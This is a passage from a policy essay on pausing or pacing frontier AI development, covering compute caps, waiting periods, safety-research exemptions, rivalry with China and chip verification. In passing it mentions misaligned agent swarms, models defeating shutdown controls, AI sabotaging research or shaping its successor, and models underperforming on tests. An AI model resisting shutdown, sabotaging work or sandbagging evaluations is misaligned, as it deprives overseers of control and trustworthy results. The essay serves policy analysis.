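Government testers could see redacted evidence and couldn't lose their access for criticising a company. They would need a lot of money and specialist staff, whom AI companies can usually pay more. For comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026. Testers would also be a target for spies. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging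 Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A government agency that had a right of access but couldn't run good tests might be worse than METR.

Whistleblower protection is the remedy most likely to reveal a hidden model or faked approvals, because employees may be the only people who know about them. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed that nobody was reading the approvals might not qualify.

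The British draft could discourage such an engineer. It treats anyone who takes part in an offence as having committed it, unless they had no such intention or couldn't reasonably have known. Someone who reported illegal automated research might therefore be confessing to a crime that carries a life sentence. Judges would have to take cooperation into account when sentencing, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would want more certainty. Competition authorities solve a similar problem by offering immunity to the first member of a cartel to come forward, and an AI law could offer the same to the first employee to report a violation.

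## What the pause would stop, and whether rivals would stop too

Suppose inspectors find that AI agents run most of a company's research, and officials order the company to stop training its next model. The company could give the idle chips to those agents to run more experiments, and the pause would then speed up the research that triggered it.

A pause has to stop the right activity. Even then, it may achieve little if it ends too soon or if other companies and countries carry on.

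### The pacing proposals

Much of the recent debate is about pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, with or without a stop. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing but did not yet call for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary.

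That wording attracted people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was due. According to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it was safe.

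Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside every company, having companies in democracies agree on limits together, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

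In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead wants a law with five elements, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models, and an agency could later lengthen the wait.

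Anthropic also announced that it will try a 14-day version of the wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

The Institute for Progress's plan would move chips and staff to safer work only at companies that crossed a set threshold for risky automated research. Fist and colleagues point out that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. They mainly want to prevent daily jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking ability.

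### What each restriction leaves running

An order to end one training run is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but the company keeps its data, its staff and a partly trained model. A ban on all training above a certain size is stronger because it applies to every company and no company can get around it by starting a second large run.

Neither order stops a company from automating research with existing models. It can still run the model that set off the trigger, because a limit on training doesn't cover running a model. The model's agents can write faster code, build new reinforcement learning tasks, and test ideas on models far below the size limit. When the ban ends, the company can use everything they found.

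Anthropic's six-week delay shows how large this gap may be. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The estimate comes from the group's computer model, which projects when AI will reach various abilities with and without a given restriction. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

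Two to three days is about 6% of the six-week delay. The share is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, the company can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the model should be better than one started in November.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right, because Amodei is considering how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is considering how little extra time everyone gets before AI becomes dangerous.

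The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer because the lost research progress has had more time to accumulate.

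A cap on computing power would slow research more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would cap the first share and let the company use the rest for purposes such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that to be too little by itself, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

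A simple formula shows why a cap works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments:

speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A cap on research computing would slow a company more if it had automated more of its research. If the cap cut research computing from 64% to 15% of the company's total and labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about half its old speed, since (15/64)^0.45 is 0.52. But AI agents run on the same chips, so if they did all the research and the cap cut their number in the same proportion, progress would fall to 23% of its old speed.

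A cap on the share of computing power used for research weakens as a company buys more chips. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of the new total would match its old research computing budget after about 16 months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests capping research at a fixed amount instead, such as a tenth of computing spending at the end of 2026.

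The table compares these restrictions. All the numerical estimates come from the AI Futures Project, so an error in its model could affect them all.

| Restriction | What stops | What continues | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | That run | All other research | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Ban on training above a set size | Large runs at every company | Automated research on existing models, small runs | No estimate |
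| 14-day wait for each new model | Capability research with the newest model | Training, and research with older models | 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | The same | The same | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | Most capability research | Customer service, safety research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |
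| Halt to all improvement of models | Training and capability research | Use of existing models | Up to the length of the halt |

The 60–90 day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

Caps and waiting periods slow research in different ways, so a law could use both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps because they take effect at once, but think waiting periods have better long-term effects. Earlier, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. This restriction probably best fits a law triggered by automated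 research, because it removes the newest systems from the work that set off the trigger.

Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that resource limits are easy to game, and would combine them in sequence with safety standards and speed limits.

### Whether to exempt safety research

A pause is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safer, but much of safety research now depends on AI. A law that stopped all automated AI research would also stop the safety work that could justify ending the pause.

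Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act for long by themselves, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study, but now they have plenty. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. That argument supports exempting alignment research from a pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait does exempt it, since the wait covers only research meant to improve capabilities.

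Safety research often makes models more capable too. Anthropic's project on weak teachers and strong students was safety research, but its agents were looking for ways to get more ability out of a larger model. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. The agents, chips and experiments also look much the same in safety and capability research, so a company could relabel much of its capability research as safety research.

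Larsen and Dean would close this loophole by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The rule could also prevent some of the most useful safety work, and they admit that there are many borderline cases.

Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. In one of their options, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would therefore have to share its discoveries with rivals. At most 5% would remain for secret capability research, so if a fifth of the safety work improved capabilities, the computing power used to make models more capable would double. Publication would also make any capability advances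 from the safety work available to everyone, including developers in countries without a pause.

It also matters who gives up computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capability research. When full-speed development had a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cut that to 51%. Even the best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most about one more percentage point. Slowing down therefore seems to add little in Gan's model, which doesn't test a long pause because it limits how long a regulator can delay any capability. Gan also found that companies would lose little by committing to a fixed safety share in advance, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

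A law could reasonably exempt a fixed amount of safety research that uses older models and is open to inspectors. It shouldn't exempt work done by a model that has defeated its shutdown controls. If people can't trust that model to shut down, they can't rely on it to design its successor's safeguards. Researchers would still need to study the model, which they could do on isolated machines.

### Who could end a pause

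Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic decides its security and alignment are good enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first proposed limits. A company in the lead could benefit from a rule that slowed everyone. OpenAI also wrote in its proposals for a federal framework that no single company should decide how fast AI develops.

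The 2026 bills would give governments the final say but differ on whether the pause ends when a time limit runs out or when officials are ready. The pause could also end when the developer produces convincing evidence that its model is safe, which engineers call a safety case.

Westover thinks a safety case is the wrong test for now, because nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and would probably approve dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others, or keep the pause going too long. He also objects to waiting for a particular model to fail its test, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

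Lifland accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements. He still wants them to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Lifland and colleagues suggest eventually capping risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company that stayed exactly at that cap would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99¹²). No existing method can distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

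The evidence a company needs to restart training should match what triggered the pause. If the trigger was automated research, the company should show that its staff understand the research again, and if it was resistance to shutdown, that testers can't get the model to defeat the stop controls. Both requirements are narrower than proving that a model is safe, so a company has a realistic chance of meeting them.

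Restarting after a pause can be dangerous because some progress continues in the meantime. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. If a one-year pause stopped only large training runs, companies would keep buying chips and finding better algorithms. Their first run afterwards could then make the ninefold jump in one step, with no intermediate models to test. If research stopped too, the jump would be about threefold. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position.

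It would help to limit how fast companies can scale up after the pause. If they could raise effective computing by no more than 1.73-fold each quarter, the ninefold gain would take a year (1.73⁴ ≈ 9), and testers could examine four smaller steps. Lawmakers should include this limit in the original law, since companies will be impatient when the pause ends.

### Rival companies

Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but each does best if it continues while the other slows down, and worst if it slows down alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no single company could risk starting one.

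A national law mostly solves this problem among companies in one country, because it binds them all at once. It also removes the need for rivals to agree among themselves to limit what they produce, which competition law can punish. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

A trigger that applies to one company at a time solves much less than one that applies to all of them. If only the leading company has crossed the threshold, its competitors can use the pause to catch up, and each might then have to stop there too. That would still keep all of them near the threshold, but the first company would lose its lead, so it would have a strong reason to avoid being the first to report crossing it. A law could weaken that incentive by stopping the company that crosses the threshold and slowing every other frontier company at the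 same time.

Slowing down may set a company back less than it fears. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

### China and open-weight models

China is the most common reason people give for rejecting an American pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A year-long pause in the United States alone could use up that lead.

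The American lead might last longer, because part of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and they may also obtain stolen algorithms or weights. Lifland and colleagues therefore argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well. Suppose American progress stops completely with a lead of nine months. Chinese developers would catch up in nine months at their old speed, but in 18 if half of that speed had come from copying. The half is only an illustration. Chinese developers could also keep learning from models already on the market for some time, which would delay the slowdown.

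Parrack argues that the more important lead is in chips, where the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. The leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese one, which Parrack thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The United States could then give up part of its lead in models and recover it later. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if export controls broke down or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

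The United States and China may have different goals in AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, argues that China cares more about putting AI into robots, drones and factories than about reaching superintelligence first. If that is still true, an American pause on training would set America back less than people assume, especially if companies used their chips to deploy existing AI more widely. But Chinese leaders could change their minds after seeing AI speed up research in America.

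How much any lead helps depends on how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls. That lead would cover a pause of the same length. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slowdown, and no plausible lead is that long. Lifland thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China refused, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

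Open-weight models limit what any pause can do. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, train it further or use it for research, and no government can recall the copies. If Chinese developers trail by 6 to 12 months and publish their weights, an ability that triggers a pause in America could be available to download within a year. Leicht worries that an open version of Claude Mythos could arrive while cyberdefenders are still struggling with the original. A pause can't prevent that by itself, but it can stop the most capable models from advancing further while people repair their defences.

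### Offering chips in return

America's advantage in chips could also help it reach an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. China would then have a reason to limit its own developers, and America could withhold chips if those developers broke the limits.

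The problem with this bargain is that it offers China, in return for cooperation, the same chips that provide the lead Parrack relies on if cooperation fails. A country that took the chips and then broke the agreement would be more dangerous than before. Selling the chips in instalments or renting out computing power in data centres that both sides can inspect would reduce the risk. The offer would also lose its value as China learned to make better chips of its own.

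*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would deal with China mainly through other restrictions and supports several bills for that purpose, including one on chip security. These restrictions would protect America's lead but leave the country with less to offer.

MIRI's draft agreement depends less on anyone being ahead, because it would hold all its members to the same limits. It covers large training runs and also research into better training methods, which Anthropic's six-week delay leaves out. Its low thresholds make it hard to enforce, though. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in two servers, would reach the threshold for required approval and monitoring in about 23 days.

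### Why chips are easier to check

Each side of an agreement needs a way to check whether the other is keeping it. The ratings below suggest that inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what people do with them.

| What an inspector wants to know | Evidence | Difficulty of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips somebody has | Sales records, deliveries, visits to data centres | High for thousands of chips, low for ten |
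| How hard the chips are working | Electricity use and logs | Fairly high |
| Whether they are training a model or serving customers | Logs of code, data and models | Moderate |
| Whether an experiment makes AI more capable | Project records and expert judgement | Low |
| How capable the resulting model is | Tests | Low if the model or its developer underperforms |

Chips are easier to track than ideas because they stay in one place and draw a lot of power, while a researcher can carry an idea for a better training method across a border. But counting chips isn't enough to enforce a halt to automated research, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Inspections would have to go at least as far as the third row of the table describes, or the fourth if the law has a safety exemption.

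The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could provide that evidence. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started each job and which other jobs or agents it launched. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

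Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, picked at random, with likelihood proportional to the computing each uses. If 5% of the computing used by all such projects actually went to capability research, a single report would have a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.95³⁰). At 1%, the chance would be 26% for a single report, and a year of reports would almost certainly include one, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as capability research.

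Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined company could evade the basic version by doing research on chips it rents elsewhere or by misclassifying its projects. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is a serious breach but still far below 64%.

Within one country, auditors can enter companies' buildings and prosecutors can punish false reports. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could therefore require pacing at home today with almost no preparation. Checking a rival country is much harder, since it won't let foreign inspectors read its companies' code. Researchers would need to develop equipment that can confirm what chips are doing without revealing trade or military secrets.

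Fist and colleagues want a consortium of government and industry to build and test such equipment, including a data centre where outsiders could verify every use. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. According to Amodei, the White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to limit AI could start with declared data centres and counts of their chips, which require only inspectors and electricity meters. It could add checks on research once the equipment works.
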